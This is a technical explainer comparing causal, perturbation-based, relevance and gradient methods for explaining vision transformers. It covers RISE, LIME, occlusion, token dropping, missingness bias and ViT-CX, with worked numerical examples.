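# Causal and perturbation-based explanations of vision transformers, compared with relevance and gradient methods

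## Vision transformers, saliency maps and what makes an explanation causal

A vision transformer is a neural network that classifies an image by cutting it into small squares, called patches, and combining information from them over a series of layers. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) took the design almost unchanged from networks built for text. They showed that with enough training images it could match or beat convolutional networks, an older design that builds outwards from small neighbourhoods of pixels. The network outputs a probability for each class, such as 0.97 for "goldfish", but doesn't show which part of the photograph that probability came from.

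Explanation methods try to show which parts of an image mattered to a vision transformer's output, usually with a heat map laid over the image. Causal methods change something in the image or inside the network and record how the output changes, while relevance and gradient methods compute their answer from one pass on the unchanged image. The two approaches can pick out different patches for the same image and network. Much of this disagreement arises because transformers mix information between patches, and because "which part mattered?" can mean more than one thing.

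### From 224 by 224 pixels to a class score

Many experiments on explaining vision transformers use ViT-B/16, the "Base" model with patches of 16 by 16 pixels. It divides an image of 224 by 224 pixels into a 14 by 14 grid of 196 patches. Each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 colour values, which a learned matrix turns into a vector of 768 numbers, the patch's token. (The two 768s match by coincidence; the Large model's tokens have 1,024 numbers.) The network then adds a learned position vector to each token, because attention on its own ignores where a patch was in the image.

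The model adds a [CLS] token to the 196 patch tokens to gather information from them. This token does not correspond to any patch and starts from the same learned vector for every image.

The 197 tokens pass through 12 blocks. Each block has an attention step, in which tokens exchange information, and then a small two-layer network, the MLP, which processes each token separately. A patch embedding is the vector that a patch's token holds at a given layer. After the twelfth block, a linear layer takes only the [CLS] vector and produces one number per class, the logit. A softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that sum to 1. The linear layer does not use the 196 final patch tokens, so no gradient of the class score reaches them. Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) had to work around this in *Does Explainability Transfer?* when they applied gradient-based maps to this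 network.

"Class score" can mean the logit or the probability, and the choice can change the explanation. Suppose a network has two classes, with a logit of 4 for goldfish and 2 for tench. The probability of goldfish is then 0.88. If an edit to the image lowers the tench logit to 0 and leaves the goldfish logit unchanged, the probability of goldfish rises to 0.98. A method that measures the probability would record an increase in the goldfish score, while one that measures the goldfish logit would record no change.

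### Why a late patch token carries information from other patches

In the attention step, each token produces a query vector *q*, a key vector *k* and a value vector *v*, all by multiplication with learned matrices. The match between the query of token *i* and the key of token *j* sets how much of *j*'s value flows into *i*:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})}, \qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j$$

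Here *d* is the length of the query and key vectors. If three tokens have scaled matches of 2, 1 and 0, their weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the output is the sum of the three value vectors multiplied by these weights. Each block of ViT-B/16 runs 12 of these computations, called heads, in parallel. Each head uses vectors of length 64, and a final matrix combines the heads' results.

The output of attention does not replace the token. A residual connection adds it to what was there before:

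$$z' = z + \text{Attention}(\text{LN}(z)), \qquad z_{\text{next}} = z' + \text{MLP}(\text{LN}(z'))$$

Layer normalisation (LN) rescales each vector. A token at block 10 is a running sum of its own patch's content and everything that attention and the MLPs have added since. This mixing starts in the lowest layers, where Dosovitskiy and colleagues found heads that already attend to most of the image. They also found that the average distance over which heads gather information grew with depth. Information also travels indirectly, from patch A to patch B in one block and from B to C in the next.

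There is some dispute about how much the tokens have mixed by the final block. In *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021) compared final-block tokens with the input patches and found that, away from the image edges, each token still most resembled the patch at its own position. They attributed this to the residual connections. When they trained networks without these connections in one block, the layers before and after that block bore little resemblance to each other. They also found that new classifiers trained on single patch tokens did poorly if the network had been trained with a [CLS] token.

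In *What do Vision Transformers Learn?*, Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022) got nearly the opposite result for the last layer. They took the part of ViT-B/16 that normally converts the [CLS] vector into classes and applied it, without retraining, to one final patch token at a time. It still classified 75.75% of ImageNet validation images correctly on average, compared with 84.20% for the normal network. The two studies used different networks and readouts, so neither result refutes the other. Both groups found that patches keep strong information about their position through most of the network. They disagree about how much information a patch token also holds about the whole image's class in the last layer.

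In *Keeping Parts Honest*, Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026) studied classifiers that use a transformer's patch tokens to attribute a decision to parts of an object, such as a bird's wing. When they replaced a part's pixels with the mean colour, existing models still attributed 75–95% of the original evidence to that part, which must have come from the rest of the image. These classifiers are purpose-built, but the information leaks through the same attention mechanism that plain ViT-B/16 uses. A heat map drawn from late tokens shows where information sits in the network, which can differ from where it entered.

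### Saliency maps

A saliency map assigns each pixel or patch a number for its importance to one class score. On ViT-B/16, a map of patches has 14 by 14 values, which software then enlarges to the size of the image. The same image can have different maps for different classes. In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) show a photograph of sheep in which a convolutional network also detected a cow, and their map for "cow" highlights the one black sheep.

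The values in a saliency map are usually relative. Xie, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ViT-CX*, rescale every map so that its lowest value becomes 0 and its highest 1. The brightest patch therefore looks equally bright whether its effect on the score was large or tiny. Nishankar and colleagues take absolute values before rescaling, so a patch that counts against the class can look as bright as one that counts for it.

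There are three main ways to make such a map:

- Intervene and measure: change part of the image or of the network's internal state, run the network again and score the part by how the output responds, as ViT-CX does with masks built from the network's own patch embeddings.
- Divide the output backwards: start from the class score and share it out, layer by layer, among the units that produced it until every patch has a portion, called its relevance.
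- Use gradients: calculate how fast the class score would change under a minute change to each pixel or internal activation, and build the map from those rates.

A gradient describes the effect of a very small change to the input, so it can miss the effect of a large one, such as covering a patch. If the goldfish probability has levelled off at 0.99, changing any pixel slightly barely affects it, but hiding the fish may reduce it to zero. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026), a paper on finding small sets of pixels that preserve a network's output, makes the related point that pixels with small gradients may still be necessary. It demonstrates its method on a vision transformer, among other networks.

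### What "causal" claims, and what it leaves open

In this literature, a causal claim is about the network. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, treat an algorithm's inputs as causes of its output, regardless of the causal relations in the outside world. Dabkowski and Gal (2017), in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, give the example of a training set in which only the polar bear pictures contain snow. A classifier could label every bear correctly by detecting snow. Painting out the snow would then lower the "polar bear" score, so the snow would be a cause of the output, even though snow does not cause an animal to be a polar bear.

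The claim rests on the difference between observing a value and setting it. Janzing and colleagues use a function of two inputs, each 0 or 1, that returns the first: *f*(*x*₁, *x*₂) = *x*₁. In the data the two inputs always agree, and each value occurs half the time. Someone who observes *x*₂ = 1 can predict with certainty that the output is 1, because *x*₁ must be 1 too. But if someone sets *x*₂ to 1 and lets *x*₁ vary as usual, the average output stays at ½, because *x*₂ has no effect on the output.

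An intervention is a deliberate change to an input or an internal activation, made to see how the output responds. It answers what the philosopher James Woodward calls a what-would-have-been-different question, and *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning* (2020) applies this idea to prediction algorithms.

Interventions inside a network follow the same logic. In *Vision Transformers Need Separated Local and Global Information Processing*, Ma, Garg and Lucey (2026) investigated why some background patches in the self-supervised transformer DINOv2-L develop abnormally large token vectors. These patches first showed unusual attention to the [CLS] token, and their vectors grew a few blocks later. When the researchers blocked attention from patches to [CLS] throughout the network, the average size of the abnormal vectors fell from 523 to 124. The timing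 alone could not show that attention to [CLS] contributed to the large vectors, but the drop after blocking it supports that claim.

Every intervention must replace what it removes. For an image region, the replacement value might be black, blur or noise, and it is never quite neutral. Dabkowski and Gal point out that filling a region with green may suggest grass, and so raise the scores for animals that often stand on it. A measured effect is therefore always the effect of swapping the original content for that particular replacement.

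### Necessity and sufficiency

Hiding a region tests whether it was necessary for the prediction, and hiding everything else tests whether it was sufficient. Kelly and Chockler (2025) formalize both tests in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, where each pixel either keeps its original value or takes a masking value. A sufficient explanation is a minimal set of pixels that yields the original class when all other pixels are masked. A necessary explanation is a minimal set that changes the class when masked while all other pixels keep their original values. A set is minimal if no smaller set within it would do the same.

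The smallest region that is enough for a prediction can differ greatly from the smallest region whose removal destroys it. Dabkowski and Gal show this with a photograph of several seals. The smallest sufficient region they found contains part of one animal's face, including the whiskers, and the classifier still predicts "seal" with over 90% confidence. The smallest region whose removal destroys the prediction is far larger, because it has to cover the evidence from all the seals. This is causal overdetermination, where several separate regions would each suffice, so no single seal is necessary while the others remain. A method that hides one seal at a time could therefore assign no importance to any of them.

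Adding more of the original image to a sufficient set of pixels doesn't always increase support for the class. In one of Kelly and Chockler's examples, a small set of pixels is enough for a convolutional network to output "ladybug". Adding at most 20 more pixels from the same photograph changes the output to "eft", a young newt, although the network classifies the complete photograph as a ladybug.

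Their definitions also depend only on which class ranks first, which can hide a large loss of confidence. For example, the network labels one picture "washbasin" with a probability of 0.6. The sufficient set alone still gets that label, but with a probability of only 0.04. Saliency methods mostly track the score itself, so they would treat this as a large drop.

### Scoring a map: Deletion, Insertion and the Pointing Game

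Petsiuk and colleagues introduced the two scores that most later papers report. For the Deletion score, rank the pixels by saliency, remove them from the highest down, and record the probability of the class as you go. The score is the area under the resulting curve. If the map has found what the network relies on, the probability should collapse early, so low is good. Suppose two maps of the same image give these invented probabilities:

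| Share of pixels removed | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map A | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Map B | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.00 |

Joining the points with straight lines and adding up the strips gives map A an area of 0.25 × (0.90/2 + 0.40 + 0.10 + 0.05 + 0.00/2) = 0.25. Map B has an area of 0.51, so map A scores better. Real evaluations use many more steps and average over many images.

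The Insertion score reverses this process. It starts from an image with the content removed, reveals pixels from most to least salient, and again measures the area under the probability curve, but here a higher score is better. If the probabilities were 0.05, 0.60, 0.80, 0.85 and 0.90, the score would be 0.68. Deletion is closer to a test of necessity and Insertion to a test of sufficiency, though both score an ordering of all the pixels and neither searches for a minimal set.

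For the deletion test, Petsiuk and colleagues replace removed pixels with a constant colour, because a good classifier can often infer the content of a small blurred patch from its surroundings. For the insertion test, they start from a heavily blurred image, because a classifier might label an oval patch revealed on a plain canvas as a balloon.

Such choices, along with the network under test, change the scores considerably. Xie and colleagues report a Deletion score of 0.161 for ViT-CX on ViT-B/16. *Causal Attribution via Activation Patching* (Izadi, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) reports 48.57, on a scale of 0 to 100, for the same method on the larger ViT-L/16. Only scores from the same experiment are worth comparing. Another objection to both measures is that they feed the network half-erased images unlike those it was trained on.

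The Pointing Game checks whether the most salient pixel falls on the object that people have labelled, usually by drawing a rectangle round it. It involves no intervention. The score is the fraction of hits. Even random points score high, because labelled objects tend to be large and central. On the 1,000 images that Nishankar and colleagues used, a randomly placed point scored about 0.61.

It also measures agreement with people rather than faithfulness, which is how well a map reflects what the network uses. If a classifier recognises cars partly by the road beneath them, a map that peaks on the road counts as a miss even though the classifier does use the road.

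## RISE and token dropping: two ways to remove part of an image

The simplest way to find out whether a network uses part of an image is to cover that part and see how the score changes. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, did this by sliding a grey square across a photograph and recording the probability of the correct class at each position, a method called occlusion. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, covering the dog's face sharply lowered the probability of "Pomeranian", and the predicted class changed to "tennis ball". In a photograph of a car, the strongest feature in the top convolutional layer responded to text on the bodywork, but covering the wheel lowered the probability of the correct class most, so strong activity inside the network did not show which part of the image the output depended on most.

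For each position of the square, an occlusion map stores the original class score minus the score with the square in place. The map depends on the size of the square. An appendix to *Grad-CAM* (2016), a paper on gradient-based maps, compares squares from 10 to 90 pixels wide and uses 35 as a compromise between sharpness and smoothness. Petsiuk and colleagues moved a 64-pixel square 8 pixels at a time, which makes 21 × 21 = 441 positions on a 224-pixel image. On ViT-B/16, this square covers exactly 16 patches when it lines up with the patch grid and overlaps as many as 25 when it doesn't.

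Occlusion hides one area at a time, so it has the same problem with overdetermination as in the photograph of the seals. Suppose the probability is 0.9 when at least one of two goldfish is visible and 0.1 when neither is. Covering just one fish with a small square leaves the probability at 0.9, so occlusion gives each fish a value of zero.

### RISE: thousands of random masks

RISE, the method of Petsiuk and colleagues, hides many areas at once in random combinations. It treats the network as a black box and needs only its input and output. With their settings, the procedure is:

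1. Fill a 7 by 7 grid with zeros and ones at random, with an equal chance of each.
2. Enlarge the grid smoothly to 256 by 256 pixels and cut out a 224 by 224 window at a random offset. This gives a mask with soft edges and values from 0 to 1.
3. Multiply the image by the mask, which dims the hidden areas to black. Run the network once and record the class probability.
4. Repeat this with thousands of masks, then average the masks, giving each one a weight equal to its probability.

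The masks are coarse for two reasons. Switching single pixels on and off can produce erratic scores, because networks sometimes react strongly to tiny changes. The coarse grid also has far fewer possible masks, 2^49 compared with 2^50,176 for masking each pixel separately, so a sample of a few thousand covers it much better.

A small invented case shows the arithmetic. An image has three regions, and four masks give these goldfish probabilities:

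| Mask | Fish | Plant | Gravel | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | visible | visible | hidden | 0.94 |
| 2 | visible | hidden | visible | 0.90 |
| 3 | hidden | visible | visible | 0.14 |
| 4 | hidden | hidden | hidden | 0.10 |

Each region's value is the average probability over the masks that show it. The fish gets (0.94 + 0.90)/2 = 0.92, the plant 0.54 and the gravel 0.52. The gravel has no effect in this example, so its 0.52 is the average over all four masks. A RISE map therefore has a baseline well above zero, and only differences from that baseline are informative.

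### What a RISE value estimates

Write *I* for the image, *M* for a random mask, ⊙ for pixel-by-pixel multiplication and *f* for the class probability. Petsiuk and colleagues define the importance of a pixel λ as the expected probability given that the mask shows it:

$$S(\lambda) = \mathbb{E}\left[f(I \odot M) \mid M(\lambda) = 1\right] = \frac{1}{P[M(\lambda)=1]} \sum_m f(I \odot m)\, m(\lambda)\, P[M=m]$$

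The second form follows because *m*(λ) is 1 for masks that show the pixel and 0 for the others, so the sum keeps only the masks that show it. Nobody can run the network on every possible mask, so RISE replaces the sum with a sample of *N* masks:

$$S(\lambda) \approx \frac{1}{N \cdot \mathbb{E}[M(\lambda)]} \sum_{i=1}^{N} f(I \odot M_i)\, M_i(\lambda)$$

The definition matches exactly only when masks contain just zeros and ones, a simplification that *Explaining by Removing* (2020), a survey of removal-based methods, acknowledges. When masks have soft edges, a half-dimmed pixel counts as half visible.

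This is an interventional estimate because chance alone decides what each mask shows. The content of the photograph has no influence on it. As in a randomised trial, the masks that show a region and the masks that hide it differ systematically only in that region, so a difference in their average scores is an effect of showing it. If a region is visible with probability *p*, a little algebra gives:

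$$S(\lambda) - \mathbb{E}[f] = (1-p)\left(\mathbb{E}[f \mid \text{visible}] - \mathbb{E}[f \mid \text{hidden}]\right)$$

With *p* = ½, a region's height above the floor is half its average effect. For the fish in the table, the height is 0.92 − 0.52 = 0.40, and showing the fish raises the average by 0.80. In the picture with two goldfish, a random mask hides the other fish half the time, and in those cases showing this fish adds 0.8. Each fish therefore has an average effect of 0.4, whereas under occlusion it was zero.

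Janzing and colleagues explain what would go wrong without this independence in their critique of SHAP, a popular tool for scoring a model's inputs. SHAP's theoretical justification assumes that dropped inputs are replaced with values that are likely given the remaining ones. In a photograph of a fish, a dropped tail would then be replaced with another tail. They argue that the replacement should ignore the remaining inputs. RISE meets that condition crudely, by always using black.

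Although RISE assigns a value to each pixel, that value describes an area about 32 pixels wide, the width of two ViT-B/16 patches. Each grid cell is 32 pixels wide, and neighbouring pixels share a cell, so a mask that shows one nearly always shows the others.

RISE maps also contain sampling noise. Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks for one convolutional network and 8,000 for another, with one forward pass per mask, and still found background noise in some maps, especially when objects varied in size. Part of this noise arises because RISE divides each pixel's total by the expected number of masks that show the pixel. If a pixel is visible in 1% more masks than expected, its value comes out about 1% too high, and chance differences of that size are normal with 8,000 masks. Dividing by the actual count would remove this part of the noise.

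### LIME: a regression on the same kind of data

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), also switches random combinations of regions on and off. Its regions are superpixels, irregular areas of similar colour, and it greys out the ones it removes. It then fits a linear model that predicts the network's score from the list of visible regions, and the coefficients become the explanation. For the four masks in the table, the fitted line is:

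score = 0.10 + 0.80 × fish + 0.04 × plant + 0 × gravel

When regions switch on and off independently and every sample counts equally, these coefficients estimate the average effects that RISE halves and adds to its floor. LIME departs from this by giving more weight to samples that resemble the original image. It minimises

$$\sum_{z} \pi(z)\left(f(z) - w \cdot z'\right)^2, \qquad \pi(z) = \exp\left(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2\right)$$

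where *z*′ lists the visible regions, *z* is the resulting image, *w* holds the coefficients and *D* measures the distance to the original image *x*. It also keeps only a limited number of regions, ten in the image example that Ribeiro and colleagues show.

They name two limits of their method. A linear model may fit badly if the network is strongly non-linear even near the original image, although the size of the fitting error helps show when this happens. And switching regions off can't explain a prediction that depends on a property of the whole picture, such as when a classifier labels sepia-toned photographs "retro".

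Occlusion, RISE and LIME use only the network's inputs and outputs, so they work on any architecture, and Nishankar and colleagues could run all three on every network in their comparison. The drawback is that their explanations depend entirely on how the network responds to a damaged image.

### Missingness bias

A black square placed over part of an image is itself image content. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out patches of a flatworm photograph and ran ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, on the result. Depending on which patches were missing, the network classified the image as "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling". A grid of black squares looks a bit like a crossword. Missingness bias is this kind of error, caused by the replacement value or the shape of the hole rather than by the loss of content.

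This bias distorts the explanation. If blacking out any patch shifts the model's prediction towards "crossword puzzle", the "flatworm" score drops, and RISE and LIME attribute the drop to whichever patches were hidden, including patches of empty background.

Jain and colleagues also tried filling the removed parts with the average colour of the dataset, a random colour for each image and a random colour for each pixel. The results were much the same as with black. Blurring reduced the bias but left information behind, so they could still roughly tell what many fully blurred images showed.

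### How token dropping works

A convolutional network needs a complete rectangle of pixels, so any removed pixels must be replaced with something. A plain vision transformer works on a set of tokens, and its attention step does not need exactly 196 of them. Jain and colleagues used this to remove patches without a replacement value. The network first cuts the whole image into patches and adds the position vectors as usual. The experimenter then deletes the tokens of the unwanted patches and passes the rest, together with [CLS], through the blocks. Each remaining token keeps the position vector for its original place in the image.

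Blocking all attention to the unwanted tokens has the same effect on the [CLS] output as dropping them, because every other step in the network processes each token separately. A blacked-out patch still has a token, whose key can draw attention and whose value contributes to the other tokens.

Dropping a token has a side effect too. Attention weights must sum to 1, so the weights on the remaining tokens rise. In the earlier example with weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, dropping the first token raises the other two to 0.73 and 0.27. The third token then contributes three times as much, although the token itself has not changed.

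Experimenters must delete a patch's token before the first block to remove its content, because after that the other tokens already contain some of it. A token can't be partly present, so token dropping can't use the soft-edged masks of RISE. To remove superpixels, Jain and colleagues dropped every token that each superpixel touched, which removes slightly more than intended. The positions of the remaining tokens still reveal the outline of the removed region, so dropping tokens doesn't remove silhouettes.

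Terminology varies between papers. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, compares six ways of removing an input. The one called "patch drop" replaces tokens with those from a black or grey copy of the image. Attention masking is the closest of the six to dropping in the sense used here.

### The 2022 comparison of ResNet-50 and ViT-S

Jain and colleagues tested both kinds of removal on 10,000 ImageNet validation images. They blacked out 16-by-16-pixel patches for ResNet-50 and dropped the corresponding tokens for ViT-S, a small vision transformer of similar size (22 million parameters against 26 million). They removed patches in random order, most salient first, or least salient first, using the same saliency ranking for both networks.

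When half the image was removed at random, ResNet-50's predictions were concentrated in a few unrelated classes such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". ViT-S's predictions were still spread roughly evenly over the classes, as they were on whole images. ResNet-50 also changed its prediction quickly when the least salient patches were removed first, whereas ViT-S often kept its original prediction after losing large parts of the image. When ViT-S did change its prediction, the new class tended to be related to the old one. ResNet-50's new predictions were mostly irrelevant to the picture by the time a quarter of it was black.

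The researchers then tested how this affects LIME. They computed explanations with eight replacement colours, setting red, green and blue each to its minimum or maximum, and measured how much the top-ranked patches agreed for each of the 28 pairs of colours. For ResNet-50, two explanations of the same prediction agreed little more than random ones would. The ViT-S explanations necessarily agreed perfectly, because dropping tokens leaves no replacement colour to vary. Dropping tokens therefore removes an arbitrary choice, but this test does not measure whether the explanations are correct.

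A top-*k* ablation test gives better evidence on that point. It removes the *k* highest-ranked patches and checks how often the prediction changes. Jain and colleagues ranked the patches in four ways:

- by LIME on the network under test,
- by LIME on the same architecture trained from a different random seed,
- by LIME on the other architecture,
- at random.

On ResNet-50, all four rankings changed predictions at about the same rate, so the test did not separate the explanations from the random ranking. On ViT-S, the network's own explanation did best, and the explanation from a ViT-S with a different seed came second. The ResNet-50 and random rankings had little effect. The ViT-S explanations may have had an advantage because they were produced by dropping tokens, and the test also dropped tokens.

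The main comparison changes both the network and the removal method, so it doesn't show which of them helped. An appendix separates the two by running ViT-S with blacked-out pixels. ViT-S still showed far less bias than ResNet-50 on all three measures (class shift, changed predictions and relatedness of the new answers), and dropping tokens reduced the bias further. A good part of the gap between the two networks therefore comes from the architecture. *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers* (2026) reports results consistent with this. Masking more than half of the input patches to ViT-B/16, mostly background, did not lower accuracy and in some cases raised it slightly.

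Jain and colleagues also retrained both networks on images with half the patches missing. This largely fixed the problem in ResNet-50, whose LIME explanations now beat the random ones. ViT-S behaved almost the same before and after retraining. They concluded that dropping tokens requires no retraining, which matters because retraining produces a different network from the one someone wanted to explain.

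### Transformers that need a full grid

Token dropping requires a network that accepts any subset of the tokens, which hierarchical transformers do not. *Swin Transformer* (2021) describes a network that starts from patches of 4 by 4 pixels and restricts attention to small windows of the grid. Between stages, it joins each 2 by 2 group of neighbouring tokens into one by placing their vectors end to end. If one of the four is missing, the joined vector has the wrong length. Random removal also leaves a different number of tokens in each window, but standard implementations process equal-sized windows in parallel.

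Researchers who pretrain such networks on partly hidden images have found ways around this. *Green Hierarchical Vision Transformer for Masked Image Modeling* (2022) packs the uneven windows into equal-sized groups and blocks attention between tokens from different windows. Smerkous and Wang (2026) review several such schemes in *AFFMAE* and judge that they still depend on a dense grid or need special mechanisms for particular stages. Other schemes put a learned "mask" token in each gap, which brings back a replacement value.

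Another option is to drop larger units. The image encoder of Qwen2-VL, a model that takes images and text, merges 2 by 2 groups of 14-pixel patches once, so *SpurLens* (2025) drops squares of 28 by 28 pixels. Swin merges three times, so the same approach would need squares of 32 by 32 pixels. This would leave a grid of only 7 by 7 units, and the windows would still be uneven.

### Is an image with dropped tokens familiar to the network?

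Several recent methods assume that dropping tokens solves the problem. *Identifying Critical Tokens for Accurate Predictions in Transformer-based Medical Imaging Models* (2025) discards tokens until the diagnosis changes, and presents this as free of missingness bias. In *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025) remove one of ViT-B/16's 196 tokens at a time. Relying on Jain and colleagues, they state that the reduced input stays within the network's "natural input space". This is plausible for a single token, but it doesn't follow for half the image, and Jain and colleagues' main experiments covered only two small transformers, both trained with ordinary supervision.

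Results on medical images are less encouraging. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, show a fine-tuned ViT-B/16 that correctly finds a brain tumour, then answers "healthy" once black patches cover irrelevant parts of the scan, with the tumour still in view. They measure the bias by comparing how often the network predicts each class on damaged and on clean images:

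$$\text{bias} = \sum_c q_c \ln \frac{q_c}{p_c}$$

Here *p*<sub>c</sub> is the share of clean images that the network assigns to class *c*, and *q*<sub>c</sub> is the share of damaged ones. If a network classifies half the clean scans as healthy but 80% of the damaged ones, the bias is 0.19. On one of the three imaging datasets, black patches gave a bias of 0.170. Blocking attention to the missing patches, as Jain and colleagues had proposed, reduced it only to 0.150. Filling the patches with the average colour gave 0.097, and a simple correction fitted to the network's logits gave 0.009. The measure mixes bias with the legitimate effect of losing content, because a scan that has lost its tumour ought to look healthy. But the same content was missing for every method, and on this dataset blocking attention, which uses no replacement value, did worse than filling with the average colour.

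The broadest test so far comes from Wyatt, Willoughby and colleagues (2026), in *Token Pruning Needs a Protected Sink Token*. They took eight pretrained vision transformers, kept about 10% of the patch tokens in random square blocks and checked whether the original prediction survived. Each image got 1,000 random draws. Their importance score for a token is the average class probability when it is kept minus the average when it is dropped, which is the effect that RISE estimates, with deletion in place of black. These are the shares of draws that preserved the prediction for four of the networks:

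| Network | Tokens dropped at the input | Dropped after 6 blocks | Dropped after 9 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 B/16 | 48.7% | 52.0% | 58.1% |
| DeiT B/16 | 42.3% | 50.4% | 68.9% |
| EVA-02 B/14 | 17.0% | 43.2% | 62.8% |
| SigLIP 2 B/16 | 0.9% | 8.7% | 38.8% |

Survival is higher after nine blocks than at the input in every row, which is expected if the remaining tokens have by then taken in content from the others. The first column is the relevant one for removing content. All four networks lost about the same amount of each image, so the gap between 48.7% and 0.9% must come largely from how each network handles missing tokens.

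When Wyatt and colleagues kept only the quarter of DINOv3's tokens with the highest importance scores, the model gave its original answer on about 98% of images, so removing three quarters of the tokens did not in itself disrupt the network.

SigLIP 2 is the only one of the eight without a [CLS] or other extra token. Wyatt and colleagues trace its collapse to "sink" tokens, which have unusually large vectors and hold information about the whole image. Most of the networks keep sinks in their extra tokens, which are not dropped, but SigLIP 2 forms them on ordinary patches. Protecting the five largest tokens when dropping the rest after six blocks raised survival from 8.7% to 36.6%, while protecting five random tokens raised it only to 11.7%. Protecting the largest tokens barely works at the input (2.7%), because no patch token has yet collected information from the rest of the image. The damage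 is visible in SigLIP 2's maps, which placed almost as much importance outside the labelled object as an even spread would, with peaks in the corners of the image.

Dropping fewer tokens keeps the input closer to the images a network was trained on, but it also weakens the measurement. When Wyatt and colleagues kept 75% of DINOv3's tokens instead of 10%, the measured effects shrank about tenfold and the maps concentrated less on the object. Scattering the kept tokens across the image had a similar result even at 10%, because they showed enough of the image for DINOv3 to keep its prediction whichever tokens were dropped. Removing single tokens, as Kang and colleagues do, is the mildest intervention and leaves nearly all of the redundancy among tokens in place.

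## ViT-CX: masks built from the model's own patch embeddings

RISE needs thousands of masks because it draws them at random, and most of them cut across the objects in the picture. ViT-CX builds its masks from the transformer's patch embeddings, which often differ between, say, a fish and the water around it. A few dozen masks with those outlines can replace thousands of random ones. Xie and colleagues presented the method at the AI conference IJCAI in 2023. The name is short for ViT-CausalX. The method runs the network on each masked image and treats the resulting class probability as the mask's "causal impact".

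### Score-CAM, the method ViT-CX adapts

The idea of using feature maps as masks comes from *Score-CAM*, by Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019). A convolutional layer produces feature maps, which are grids that each record how strongly one learned pattern appears at each place in the image. Grad-CAM weights each map by its average gradient and adds the maps together. Wang and colleagues found that maps with larger gradient weights did not always raise the class score more. In one photograph, the feature map covering the head had the largest weight of three (0.035, against 0.027 and 0.021), yet keeping only the area it highlighted raised the class score least.

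Score-CAM replaces the gradient with a measurement. It enlarges feature map *A*<sub>k</sub> to the size of the image *X*, rescales it to run from 0 to 1, and uses the result as a mask *H*<sub>k</sub>. The weight depends on how much the masked image raises the class score above that of a baseline image *X*<sub>b</sub>:

$$C_k = f(X \odot H_k) - f(X_b), \qquad \alpha_k = \frac{e^{C_k}}{\sum_j e^{C_j}}, \qquad L = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A_k\Big)$$

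ReLU sets negative values to zero. Wang and colleagues recommend using probabilities rather than logits for *f*, because the logit version highlighted both animals in a picture of a dog and a cat when the target class was cat. With probabilities, any two values of *C* differ by at most 1, so any two weights differ by at most a factor of *e*, about 2.7. A mask that hides the object completely therefore gets more than a third of the weight of a mask that shows it perfectly.

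Score-CAM did well on VGG-16, a convolutional network. When Wang and colleagues kept only the half of each image that the map ranked highest, the class probability fell by 31.5% on average, compared with 47.0% for RISE. On ViT-B/16, Xie and colleagues found that Score-CAM did worse than RISE on both Deletion (0.291 against 0.234) and Insertion (0.471 against 0.581). In *One Size Doesn't Fit All*, Sahar, Madni and colleagues (2026) also criticise Score-CAM because it may emphasise regions that are highly active inside the network but irrelevant to the class.

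### From 768 feature maps to about 63 masks

On ViT-B/16, ViT-CX works as follows:

1. Run the network once on the whole image and take the 196 patch embeddings from the last block, leaving out [CLS].
2. Arrange them in their 14 by 14 grid. Each position holds 768 numbers, and taking the first number at every position gives the first feature map, the second number gives the second map, and so on up to 768.
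3. Enlarge each map to 224 by 224 pixels and rescale it so that its lowest value is 0 and its highest is 1. This gives 768 masks.
4. Group similar masks and replace each group with its average.
5. Apply each remaining mask to the image, add noise to the hidden areas, run the network and compute an impact score.
6. For each pixel, add up the impact scores of all masks, each multiplied by the mask's value at that pixel. Divide by the pixel's average mask value, then rescale the map to run from 0 to 1.

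The paper takes the embeddings after the last block's attention step, while the usage example in Xie and colleagues' code takes them at the normalisation just before that step. After the attention step, patch tokens can no longer affect the class score of ViT-B/16, which depends only on [CLS]. This does not invalidate the method, because ViT-CX uses the embeddings only to shape the masks and gets its scores by running the model again on altered images.

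Earlier methods for transformers mostly used attention weights, which show how much [CLS] takes from each patch but not what the patch contains. Xie and colleagues expected the content to be more informative. Using patch content also lets ViT-CX work on networks without a [CLS] token, such as Swin.

The grouping in step 4 is possible because the 768 masks are nearly copies of one another. Xie and colleagues measured the cosine similarity of each pair:

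$$\text{sim}(M_i, M_j) = \frac{M_i \cdot M_j}{\lVert M_i \rVert \, \lVert M_j \rVert}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for masks that differ only in overall brightness. For the ViT masks, it averaged 0.92 over all pairs and all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. This is a little less striking than it looks, because masks have no negative values, and even two masks of independent random numbers between 0 and 1 would have a similarity of about 0.75. Masks from the convolutional ResNet-50 varied much more, so grouping them would lose a lot of information.

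The grouping algorithm starts with each mask in its own group and repeatedly joins the two closest groups, where distance is 1 minus the similarity. It stops when no two groups are within 0.1 of each other. On ViT-B/16 this leaves 63 masks on average, with a standard deviation of 11.

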